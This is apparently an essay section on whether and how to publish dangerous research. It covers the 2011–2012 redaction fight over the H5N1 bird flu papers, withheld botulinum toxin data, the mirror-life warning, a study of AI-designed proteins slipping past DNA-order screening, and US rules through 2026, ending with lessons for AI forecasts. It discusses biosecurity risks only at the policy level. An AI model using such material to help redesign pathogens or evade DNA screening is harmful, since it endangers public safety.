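*Science* had already asked the directors of the CDC, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases and the government's biotechnology office about the risks. All three thought the benefits far outweighed them. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Health Secretary Michael Leavitt insisted at the last minute that the NSABB examine the work as well. The CDC announced that the board had reviewed both papers and unanimously agreed that the scientific benefit outweighed the risk of misuse.

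The board didn't ask for any cuts. Shea reports that it recommended running an editorial about the security implications alongside the *Science* paper, and the biologist Philip Sharp wrote one for the same issue. An editorial can explain why scientists would rebuild such a virus, but it can't stop someone from misusing the results. The board also had little left to decide because the review came so late. By then the virus existed, five of its gene sequences were public, and both journals were ready to publish.

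Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, maintained that the journal would have published the paper whatever the board advised. Under the 1985 rule, the government could have classified the research, and because it hadn't, Kennedy considered the journal free to publish. The board approved the paper, so whether an editor would really ignore its objections wasn't tested until 2011, when the board asked for cuts to two papers on bird flu.

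## Why did the attempt to redact the bird flu papers end in full publication?

The two papers came from Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the Universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Each group had made a form of bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. When the NSABB asked for cuts, the editors of *Science* and *Nature* agreed in principle, provided that the US government found a way to get the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government didn't find one, and in 2012 both journals published revised papers with the details included.

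The H5N1 virus rarely infects people and hardly ever passes between them, but it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. (The true rate may be lower, because mild cases often go undiagnosed.) Nobody knew whether it could adapt to spread among mammals. The papers showed that it could, but they also explained how, which might help someone start a pandemic. This is a favourable case for redaction because an editor could separate the warning from the dangerous details much more cleanly than in a forecast like *AI 2027*.

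| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2011 | Fouchier describes his results at a conference in Malta |
| November 2011 | The NSABB votes for redaction |
| December 2011 | The US government accepts and announces the advice |
| January 2012 | Leading flu researchers pause some experiments |
| February 2012 | A World Health Organization (WHO) meeting favours full publication |
| 30 March 2012 | The NSABB reverses its advice |
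| 20 April 2012 | US health officials agree with the reversal |
| 27 April 2012 | The Dutch government grants Fouchier an export licence |
| May 2012 | *Nature* publishes Kawaoka's paper |
| June 2012 | *Science* publishes Fouchier's paper |

### The advice to redact

The board's first review took five and a half weeks. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu* describes hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, disliked the idea of redaction at first because he thought it could lead to more and more censorship. He changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

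The board wanted the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and data. In Bostrom's terms, it was willing to release an idea hazard to contain a data hazard. Its members explained why in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Governments could prepare for a pandemic once they knew that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but the members unanimously thought that publishing the details to everyone would do more harm than good.

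They still wanted some researchers to have the details. Laboratories that track flu could look for the same genetic changes in wild viruses, and the details might also help vaccine researchers. The advice therefore depended on a way to share the details only with selected people, and the government said in December that it was working on a secure system.

### Why nobody could deliver the details

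The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva in February to discuss the papers. Most were flu researchers, according to Butler's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. They read the full and redacted versions under tight security and agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers. They saw no practical way to limit access and thought health agencies needed the information urgently.

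They also pointed out that the groups had used standard methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what the editors had removed. This argument is weaker than it looks, because if specialists could fill the gaps, redaction would have done little harm to legitimate research while still hindering people with less skill.

The participants also worried about a framework that WHO members had adopted in 2011 after years of negotiation. Under it, countries share samples of dangerous flu viruses and receive a share of the benefits of research on them. Countries with H5N1 outbreaks might stop sending samples if the United States withheld research results. Officials in Indonesia, where bird flu had ruined poultry farmers, understood the proposed redaction as a plan to withhold those results.

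GBH's *bird flu studies mired in export control law limbo* (2012) explains how export law created a further problem. The United States controls exports of information that could help someone make weapons, but exempts basic research as long as scientists share it openly. If researchers agree to limit who sees their results, for any reason, they lose the exemption. Fouchier and Kawaoka had reluctantly accepted the board's advice to withhold the details, so both now needed licences to discuss them with colleagues abroad, even those who were supposed to receive them.

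This rule applied to the board's own review. When the board met again in March, officials had to obtain American and Dutch licences before foreign experts could read the revised papers. The experts saw them only on paper and had to hand the copies back. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* points out that, under the same rules, telling a foreign scientist in an American laboratory about controlled research counts as an export. A tiered system for flu research would have involved many such conversations.

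Tiered access may still be possible despite these obstacles. The US government already stores restricted information and vets scientists who want to handle dangerous germs, and the Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal investment might solve the remaining problems. But designing a system, choosing who would qualify and getting other governments to agree would have taken far longer than the two journals could be expected to wait.

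Work on a way to send sensitive information to vetted users could have started earlier. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario with colleagues about five years before and concluded that the government would need such a system. Steinbruner says they told the NSABB, to no effect. Paul Keim, the microbiologist who chaired the board, replied in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* that working out how to distribute the information was "not our job", and he thought it might fall to the health department. Keim was right about the board's formal duties, but the board had recommended a policy that nobody was ready to carry out.

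### The second vote

The board met for two days at the end of March to consider revised versions of the papers. Members read them in silence for two hours, then heard from the authors and other experts. Fouchier reportedly answered questions for another two hours.

The revisions made the viruses look less dangerous. Kawaoka's was a hybrid, built largely from a human flu virus that was already circulating. It hadn't killed any ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier explained that his virus was not highly lethal to ferrets that caught it through the air, although it could kill them when researchers put it directly into the animals' airways. Many people had believed Fouchier's virus was both easy to catch and deadly.

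The board also heard confidential evidence. Unpublished data on how H5N1 was changing in the wild suggested that knowing the specific mutations would help health agencies watch for dangerous strains. National security officials then gave a classified briefing on the risks. Outsiders can't judge how much weight this evidence deserved.

Finally, members learned that the access system didn't exist. Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), told them that export controls and other countries' freedom-of-information laws ruled out setting one up quickly. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, recalled hearing that it "wouldn't be possible". NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) gives a milder account, in which officials were still looking for a system. In either case, members could not rely on having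 one for these papers.

All the members present voted to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. They split 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out the disagreement:

| Question about Fouchier's paper | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse it? | Apparently not | Yes |
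| How dangerous was the virus? | It didn't appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air | It spread through the air and appeared as harmful as the wild virus |
| Would the details help health agencies? | They might improve the monitoring of wild viruses | Probably not soon, and they might distract from other mutations |
| What would secrecy cost? | It could damage international cooperation on flu | Cooperation mattered, but not enough to justify publication |

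The two groups had read the same paper and heard the same briefings. Much of their disagreement was about things nobody could yet measure, such as whether a virus that spread among ferrets would spread among people, and whether the mutations would be more useful to health agencies or to terrorists. Casadevall and Shenk (2012), in *The H5N1 Manuscript Redaction Controversy*, had already warned that experiments couldn't settle the dispute in time.

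The lack of a system for controlled access probably decided the vote on Fouchier's paper, although the board didn't include it in its official reasons. In November members could recommend redaction, and they did so unanimously. In March they effectively had to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Keim said that even the 12 who voted to publish were uneasy about how dangerous the virus might be. He and several other members still thought controlled access would have been better. If the six dissenters had backed redaction and four of the majority had joined them, the vote would have been 10 to 8 for redaction.

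For Kawaoka's paper, the new evidence about the virus is a sufficient explanation. Even Michael Osterholm, the most outspoken dissenter, voted to publish it.

### Was the board steered?

Two weeks after the meeting, someone leaked a letter in which Osterholm, a public health researcher at the University of Minnesota, accused officials of planning the agenda to produce the result they got. CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) describes the letter in detail. (Osterholm's own research centre publishes CIDRAP News, but *Nature* also reported the charge.)

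Osterholm said he wasn't alleging a sinister motive, but he thought officials had wanted a way out of an awkward situation more than a careful comparison of risks and benefits. The experts who told the board how hard the experiments would be to repeat did similar research, so the board's decision would affect their own work. Nobody working directly on H5N1 control had tested the claim that the details would help with that work. Osterholm called the classified briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard, partly because it didn't cover the risk that careless scientists might repeat the experiments in unsafe laboratories.

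Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the meeting, answered Osterholm point by point in a letter covered by CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She wrote that she had sent members the draft agenda eight days before the meeting and could find no comments from him or suggestions of other experts to invite. She said a US agriculture official and a senior WHO official had represented people who worked on controlling the virus, and many members had told her the security briefing was thorough. She also said the board's task was to judge the revised papers, not to reconsider its advice on the originals.

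Patterson's reply weakens the charge that officials deliberately kept critics out, but it doesn't address the conflict of interest. NIH had paid for both studies, and it managed the board and funded many of its members. Imperiale admitted that the thought of offending the agency had crossed his mind, though he said he had voted according to his conscience. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute that funded the research, called the idea of revenge "preposterous". But members who depend on the agency's grants may hesitate to oppose it even if no one threatens them.

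David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who also voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the board saw new data that no other scientists had reviewed, and that he didn't have enough time to assess them. The board had only two days to make a decision that nobody could reverse.

### The Dutch licence

The American decision settled the matter for Kawaoka but not for Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands and wanted to publish in an American journal. Many Dutch officials wanted to stop him. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), export control was their only legal tool. European Union rules on weapons technology covered dangerous flu viruses and information about them but exempted basic research.

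The Dutch government told Fouchier he needed a licence to send his revised paper to *Science*. He believed that once the journal had the paper, the US Constitution would protect its right to publish. He first planned to send it without a licence, although a ministry spokeswoman said he could face up to six years in prison. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence a week after American officials endorsed publication.

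Fouchier's employer then went to court over whether the government could demand a licence. In 2013 a Dutch court ruled that the work was not basic research, because making the virus spread through the air was "a practical goal". It added that scientists can't decide for themselves whether the exception for basic research applies to them, according to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In 2015 an appeal court annulled this ruling because Fouchier had already received his licence, which meant there had been nothing to decide. It didn't say whether the government had been entitled to demand one.

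The Netherlands could therefore forbid publication, which the NSABB could not. But a licence office can only allow or refuse an export. It couldn't provide a way to share the details safely, and the law it used was poorly suited to scientific communication. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch specialist in research ethics, noted that publishing in a Dutch journal might not have needed a licence, even though foreigners could have read the paper within minutes.

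### How the dispute publicised the findings

Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, didn't notice Kawaoka's paper when it arrived, because the journal receives about 10,000 a year. New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) reported that he heard about it when his editors said it needed a security review. By the following February, Osterholm was calling the bird flu papers the "two most famous unpublished manuscripts in modern science history" (quoted in Waters, *Bird Flu Research Reconsidered*).

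Fouchier started much of the alarm himself. Sandman (2012), in *Science versus Spin*, traces how his public account changed. In Malta he said the virus spread as efficiently as seasonal flu and called this very bad news. In November he told a reporter for *Science* that it was probably one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make. His employer's website stated that bird flu spread more easily among humans than scientists had thought, a claim nobody had tested. In January ABC News reported that all 40 of his ferrets had died, and he didn't publicly correct the report.

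At the end of February, with publication in doubt, Fouchier told a panel in Washington that people had misunderstood his results. He said the virus was less contagious than seasonal flu and not very lethal when it spread through the air. Sandman, a risk communication consultant, infers from statements on record that Fouchier first wanted to arouse interest and later to calm people down, but this is a guess about his motives. Sandman also found that scientists on both sides tended to accept the technical claims that suited their view on publication.

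This publicity probably influenced the first review as well as the newspaper coverage. Some people didn't understand until the Geneva meeting that the viruses weren't necessarily lethal to ferrets. If Fouchier had described his results more carefully from the start, the board might have found them less alarming. As with the milk paper, outside scrutiny improved public knowledge of the danger, but only after the exaggerated version had spread around the world.

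Arms Control Law points out that the first articles about the Malta talk, though sometimes lurid, didn't link the research to bioterrorism. The board's advice to redact the papers made that link, and it showed everyone, including anyone looking for a weapon, that a panel of experts considered these particular methods worth hiding. The advice may also have interested more scientists in the subject. The board had feared that publication would lead more laboratories to work on such viruses and make an accident more likely, and months of headlines could have had the same effect.

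It is hard to say how much attention the papers would have attracted without the dispute. Kawaoka's might have been read only by specialists. Fouchier had already made his paper famous among flu researchers, and counter-terrorism officials had noticed it, so it could no longer be published quietly by the time the board saw it.

### Why the review came so late

NIH had asked for this kind of research. In 2006 it convened a panel to choose priorities for work on bird flu, and the panel wanted experiments on how the virus might come to spread between people. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, says its members paid close attention to laboratory safety, but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

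Anyone could have seen from the plans for the bird flu projects that success would be dangerous, whereas the mousepox result had surprised the researchers. Keim thought the bird flu projects fell into at least two of the seven classes in the Fink report, since they changed which species a virus could infect and made it spread more easily. In 2007 the NSABB had recommended that institutions look for such risks at the start of a project. The government largely failed to act on the advice, because scientists resisted the extra work.

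Fouchier knew about the issue too, having sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity. According to van der Bruggen, he used the code when he began the project. Van der Bruggen argues that a code makes scientists think about misuse but doesn't settle whether a particular experiment is acceptable. A scientist who has considered misuse may still conclude that the work can continue.

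An early review could have changed the experiments, arranged in advance who would see the results, or turned down the grant. By October 2011 the viruses existed, Fouchier had described his in public, and many flu researchers had seen the papers. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the work, expected the remaining details to leak online. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* quotes him as saying that information not "born classified" can't become classified later. So even a working access system might have given less protection than the board hoped.

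The board's lack of legal power mattered less than its critics had expected. Steinbruner complained that the government had set it up "not to do anything", and it could review a paper only when officials asked. The health department had no authority over the journals, which could have published in December, but advice alone was enough to make them wait for months. More power over the journals would not have provided anywhere to send the redacted details.

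### After publication

The pause in research lasted longer than the pause in publication. In January 2012, 36 leading flu researchers agreed to stop experiments that made H5N1 spread more easily between mammals, along with further work on the new viruses. They planned a 60-day pause to allow time for an international discussion, but extended it until January 2013. US agencies that paid for or carried out such research joined in. The scientists could keep to the pause without a secure network or a new law because only a few laboratories did the work and the leaders of the field knew one another. By the time they resumed, the government had introduced rules for checking certain projects before funding them.

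*Nature* commissioned its own assessment of Kawaoka's paper, which recommended full publication. After the dispute, the journal's editors decided that they would no longer consider removing key details or limiting access to them. The editors of *Science* still wanted an international system for papers too dangerous to publish openly.

It is much less clear whether publication did any good or harm. No outbreak or attack is publicly known to have resulted from either paper. As in the milk case, this is only weak evidence that publication was safe, especially since using the results to cause harm would still have taken considerable skill. The papers could also cause harm if they encouraged more scientists to make similar viruses and one of those laboratories had an accident.

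Supporters expected the main benefit to be early warning. Scientists had already found each of the mutations in Fouchier's virus separately in nature, so finding them together in one wild virus might show that a pandemic was close. In March 2013, nine months after the second paper came out, the Congressional Research Service still described this as a possibility. Some experts thought existing monitoring was too weak to use the information, and Kawaoka himself suggested looking for dangerous traits instead of a fixed list of mutations. Osterholm said specialists at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had told him the data would not fundamentally change their work in affected countries without major new resources.

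## How have life scientists handled dangerous findings since 2012?

The bird flu papers appeared in full largely because nobody had a way to give the details only to people who needed them. Scientists have since handled dangerous findings in other ways. In 2013 the discoverers of a new botulinum toxin published their results without the toxin's gene sequence. In 2024 a group of biologists warned about "mirror life", a kind of organism that nobody had yet made. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported gaps in the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, and gave the sensitive data to an outside organisation that decides who may see it.

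| | Botulinum toxin, 2013 | Mirror life, 2024 | DNA screening, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they withhold? | The gene sequence | The whole warning, until it was ready | Sensitive data and code |
| Who decided? | The discoverers, with the journal's consent | The scientists who wrote the warning | The authors, with *Science* and the outside organisation |
| Who could still get it? | The discoverers and later a few other laboratories | Experts whom the group consulted | Applicants who pass vetting |
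| When did the restriction end? | By 2015 | December 2024 | It continues, with no fixed end date |
| What did it cost? | Others couldn't check the claim | A delay before wider scrutiny | Outsiders need permission to repeat the work |

### A toxin without its gene

Botulinum toxin is the poison that Wein and Liu imagined terrorists putting into milk. Until 2013 scientists knew of seven types, the last discovered in 1970, and had an antitoxin for each. Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health then found what looked like an eighth, which they called type H, in bacteria from a baby who had survived botulism. An antitoxin normally works only against its own type, and Scientific American reported that none of the existing ones worked against H.

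The discovery appeared in two papers in the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* that October. According to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*, the researchers kept the sequence secret so that nobody could make the toxin before an effective antitoxin existed. Science News' *Details of new botulinum toxin withheld* compared the decision with the bird flu debate. The California researchers made the same kind of cut that the NSABB had first requested, but unlike the board, they also named a condition for lifting the restriction.

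People disagreed afterwards about the government's part in this. Medical Xpress' *US researchers withhold data in botulism study* (2013) reports that Arnon told the *Sacramento Bee* the decision followed consultation with the US government. The following year George Korch, a science adviser at the federal health department, wrote to the journal to correct the record. His point in *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (2014) was apparently that officials had seen the manuscript but "did not recommend withholding the gene sequence" and set no conditions on publication. Both accounts could be true, because researchers who consult several agencies about a poison may well feel that caution is expected of them, even if no one has put it in writing.

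David Relman, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's bird flu paper, wrote a commentary to go with the botulinum papers. He argued that scientists, like doctors, have an obligation to do no harm, and that voluntary restraint can work only if they accept this obligation.

Other botulism specialists were less happy, including Eric Johnson of the University of Wisconsin, whose *Validity of Botulinum Neurotoxin Serotype H* (2014) questioned the "purported" new type. He had good reason to want more evidence. Scientists define the types by which antitoxin neutralises them, so claiming that H was a new type was more or less the same as claiming that it had no antidote. To check this, another laboratory would have to test the toxin, or at least compare its gene with the known ones, but the papers did not include what it needed to do either.

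Once other laboratories could study the toxin, they found that it closely resembled known types. Scientists at the CDC and the University of Wisconsin, including Johnson, found that an existing antitoxin neutralised it completely. CIDRAP reported when the finding came out in 2015 that the toxin was less of a threat than the first reports had described. By then the sequence was public. The restriction had lasted less than two years and ended without anyone having to invent a new antitoxin.

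The secrecy probably helped the exaggerated estimate survive, because it kept out the people best placed to correct it. Secrecy had inflated the estimate in the milk paper too. I don't think this makes the decision to withhold the sequence unreasonable. If the discoverers had been right, publishing it could have been a serious and irreversible mistake, whereas the two-year delay mostly inconvenienced a few specialists. But they could have had most of the protection with fewer drawbacks by asking an independent laboratory, already cleared to handle botulinum toxin, to repeat the antitoxin test before they announced anything.

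### A warning about something that doesn't exist

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses one form for its proteins and one for its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned that the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that it might have few natural enemies. If so, it could spread widely and do enormous damage. Nobody knows how to make one, and Adamala and colleagues thought it would take at least a decade.

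Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks. She and 37 co-authors, including Relman, first worked through the argument in private, consulting people in fields that rarely interact, such as immunology and ecology. They published the warning in *Science* in December 2024, with a technical report of about 300 pages.

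This case differs from the botulinum papers because the danger lay in the idea itself, so there was no genetic sequence to leave out. The idea was already partly public. Scientists had talked for years about making mirror cells as an interesting technical goal, but hardly anyone had noticed how harmful one might be. Publicizing that danger could give a malicious reader the goal of making one. But keeping it secret would have left well-meaning laboratories working towards a mirror cell, and funders paying for the work.

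The scientists who warned publicly about mirror bacteria justified doing so largely by the timing. Mirror bacteria were still far off, so there was time for others to check the argument and for rules to follow if it held up. The scientists said they had started out sceptical and had become deeply worried, and they asked other scientists to look for mistakes in their reasoning. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong evidence emerged that the organisms would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts.

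This reasoning seems right to me, at least for a danger so distant. A reader with bad intentions gains little from an idea that would take skilled laboratories a decade to carry out, while those laboratories can change their plans at once. The long report did carry a risk, because it gathered the reasons a mirror bacterium might be so destructive. But with only a short warning, readers would have had to trust the authors, as they did with the botulinum papers, and specialists could not have found the weak steps in the argument.

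Scientists have since met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore to discuss the findings and how to respond. In 2025, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, a footnote to a new US government policy on dangerous research went further by barring federal funds for creating mirror organisms. Officials probably would not have written the footnote without the warning.

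The restrictions still have large gaps. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the American policy, noted in September that no government had yet banned mirror life by law, and that scientists disagreed about whether to ban it. Part of the difficulty is deciding which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and Adamala and her co-authors wanted that research to continue. But some of the tools it produces could also make a mirror cell easier to build.

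So far, the warning looks like a self-defeating forecast, one that makes the outcome it predicts less likely. It had advantages that other warnings may lack. Only a few groups were working towards a mirror cell, some of them helped write the warning, and nobody expected to win a war or make a fortune by building one first. It is too early to know whether the publicity will eventually attract someone who wants to cause harm.

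### Data that you have to ask for

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested whether AI could defeat these checks. They used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins, without making any of them, and ran the designs through several screening programs. The programs missed many of the designs, but after developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of those that seemed most likely to work.

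The researchers borrowed their approach from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its developers first and the public later. The team, which included people from DNA suppliers and screening companies, began work in 2023 and kept it confidential while the developers prepared their updates. It published the paper in *Science* in October 2025, when the gap had mostly closed.

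The remaining gap was a reason not to publish everything. The paper gives the method in outline and the overall results. The sensitive data and code are with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit based in Geneva. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the paper's senior author, has described how the arrangement works:

1. The material is in several tiers according to how much harm it could do. The tiers run from fairly harmless summaries, through sensitive technical data, to the software that produced the designs.
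2. Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
3. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request.
4. Successful applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, which can include a promise not to pass it on.

IBBIS can release material to everyone if it stops being dangerous, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft funded IBBIS to keep the service going. Before publication, the authors used these provisions to settle practical questions that nobody had answered in 2012, such as who pays and who will answer requests in ten years' time.

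The tiers also avoid the all-or-nothing choice the NSABB faced in its second vote, because a student who wants to understand the study and an engineer who needs to test a screening program can receive different material.

It is less clear how well the system works in practice. There appear to be no public figures on how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has turned down or how long they waited, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee is too strict, too lenient or has little to do. IBBIS also isn't entirely independent of the research, since its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, is the paper's second author. This gives the organisation someone who understands the data, but it could be awkward if an applicant wanted the data to show that the paper was wrong.

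Vetting can't stop an approved applicant from leaking the material, or another team from doing similar work with AI tools that are already public. But as with the bird flu papers, a restriction can hinder less skilled people, and here it also gives the screening companies time to improve. One outside expert told the Science Media Centre that the important thing was that researchers had recognised the problem early, but that predicting which dangerous proteins people might design in future would be harder.

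Withholding the data doesn't seem to have weakened the warning. In June 2026 Senator Jon Ossoff cited the paper in a letter asking the White House's science office why new rules on DNA screening were so late, more than 400 days after the president ordered them (Ossoff, 2026). A senator needs to know that the software has gaps but doesn't need the list of designs that got through.

The idea of vetting users is spreading to AI tools as well as data. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which also works on biological dangers, proposes in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) that access to a tool should depend on how risky it is. For example, a program that predicts how easily a new virus will spread could help vaccine developers, but also someone who wanted to design a worse virus. NTI also favors managed access because it lets someone monitor how people use the tools.

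### Who regulates dangerous research now?

Scientists made all three of these decisions for themselves. Meanwhile, the US government was changing its own rules, mostly for experiments.

In May 2024 the Biden administration combined its separate policies on dangerous pathogens into one. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need special review, though fewer than under a proposal that had alarmed many scientists in 2023. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, gave the policy an A minus in the *New York Times*. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but regretted that the public would learn little about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

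Institutions had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the order also gave them 90 days to revise the rules on DNA screening and 180 days to produce a strategy for risky research that isn't federally funded. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), who studied how biosafety staff had interpreted the 2024 policy, describe it as introduced and "then quickly rescinded".

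The replacement was late, but two days after the order NIH announced that it would not consider new grants for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly meaning experiments that make a germ more harmful. In June it said it would suspend existing grants as well (Reason, 2025). NIH paused 40 projects. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were studies of antibodies. Scientists therefore spent more than a year under a ban whose scope nobody had properly defined.

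The U.S. government's new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came out on 20 July, ten months late. It lists seven outcomes, most of which resemble the classes of experiment that the Fink report recommended for review, though recreating an extinct germ is new. The government will not fund an experiment that is likely enough to produce one of these outcomes if the consequences could be serious. It would presumably not fund the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus today.

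A project that only might produce such an outcome goes to a new independent board, which normally has 90 days to advise the funding agency. Board members must have no conflicts of interest, which addresses one of the complaints about the bird flu review. The policy gives the NSABB no role.

A review at the proposal stage also comes earlier than the bird flu review did, but it can still miss a surprise like the mousepox result. The policy therefore requires scientists who find that their work has become dangerous to stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise or report the danger could lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. This penalty gives scientists a strong incentive to report, but it may also lead cautious ones to avoid whole subjects.

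The policy places very few requirements on publication. It counts an "information hazard" among the possible harms of an experiment, and scientists may have to agree to precautions such as telling a journal about the risks before they submit a paper. Editors, however, only "could consider" a stricter review than usual. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the official summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, states that the policy isn't meant to impede publication. Twenty-three years after the editors' statement, the decision to publish still belongs mainly to authors and journals.

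The policy would probably not have changed what happened to the three findings in this comparison. The botulinum toxin came from a patient and not from an attempt to make a germ worse. The government now refuses to fund the creation of mirror life, but anyone may publish a warning about it. The study of DNA screening took place entirely on computers, and the policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. (If someone proposes to make what a computer has designed, the policy applies.)

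Even people who wanted tighter controls have doubts about the new ones. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch as saying the policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, which had begun screening papers two decades earlier, also objected. It said that shutting down the research described in the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

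Much depends on guidance that each agency must write. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirms that the suspended projects will stay paused until NIH issues its own requirements, and gives agencies 120 days to publish theirs. That period ended in mid-November, and a week later *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of regulatory changes, still showed no such guidance from NIH.

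On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must check their customers and screen their orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Until now, suppliers have largely vouched for themselves. NIST will also try to defeat the software, much as Wittmann and his colleagues did, and can require improvements without publishing the weaknesses it finds. NIH has told its grant holders to comply by July 2027 for DNA and October 2027 for the machines.

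The screening policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, and companies that serve only those customers have little reason to pay for checks. NTI wants Congress to extend the requirement to every supplier, and members of both parties have introduced bills to do so. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, hopes suppliers will screen everyone anyway. Drew Endy of Stanford calls compulsory screening real progress, but points out that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the money.

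## What kind of review or redaction would suit forecasts of AI research?

Forecasters could learn two lessons from the biologists' experience. The bird flu review came after the scientists had finished their experiments and described them in public, so a forecaster who wants advice should ask for it while the text is still an outline. Secrecy about the botulinum toxin kept specialists from correcting an exaggerated danger, so a forecaster should hesitate to hide numbers that other people need to check. But forecasts differ from biology papers in ways that make some kinds of review useless.

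### Where the comparison with biology breaks down

An editor could have cut the mutations from Fouchier's bird flu paper and still printed its warning. *AI 2027* has much less that an editor could cut without losing the forecast. The side box on stealing model weights could be removed, but the forecast consists of the near dates, the account of AI systems improving AI systems and the race with China, which attract most of the attention.

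Forecasts of AI research also differ from flu research in who is best able to act on them. Hardly anyone with the skill to make a new flu virus wants to start a pandemic, so it made sense to look for a way to give the details to most experts and withhold them from a few other people. The leading AI companies are the organisations best able to automate AI research. They are already doing so legally, and they would pass any check of their identity or competence. They are also among the groups forecasters most want to warn.

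Forecasters don't need anyone's permission to publish. *Science* and *Nature* held back the bird flu papers for months because of advice that had no legal force, and NIH could have refused to pay for the experiments. Kokotajlo and his colleagues put *AI 2027* on their own website, as Aschenbrenner had done with *Situational Awareness*.

Forecasters have an easier task than Fouchier, who couldn't change what his virus did to ferrets. A forecaster can change the title, the order of the argument and the space each ending gets without saying anything false.

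### Who gains more from publication?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) compares how much a publication would help people who might misuse research with how much it would help people trying to protect against them. For both groups, this depends on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can apply it. For the defenders, it also depends on whether a good defence exists and how hard it is to spread.

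Disclosure usually makes sense for software flaws, because a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user online. The case is weaker for locks. In 2003 a researcher described how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The case is weaker still for nuclear engineering, because the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

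Shevlane and Dafoe were mainly concerned with deliberate attacks, but in an appendix they extend the analysis to people who use a technology carelessly or put other goals ahead of safety. That description fits a company rushing to automate its own research.

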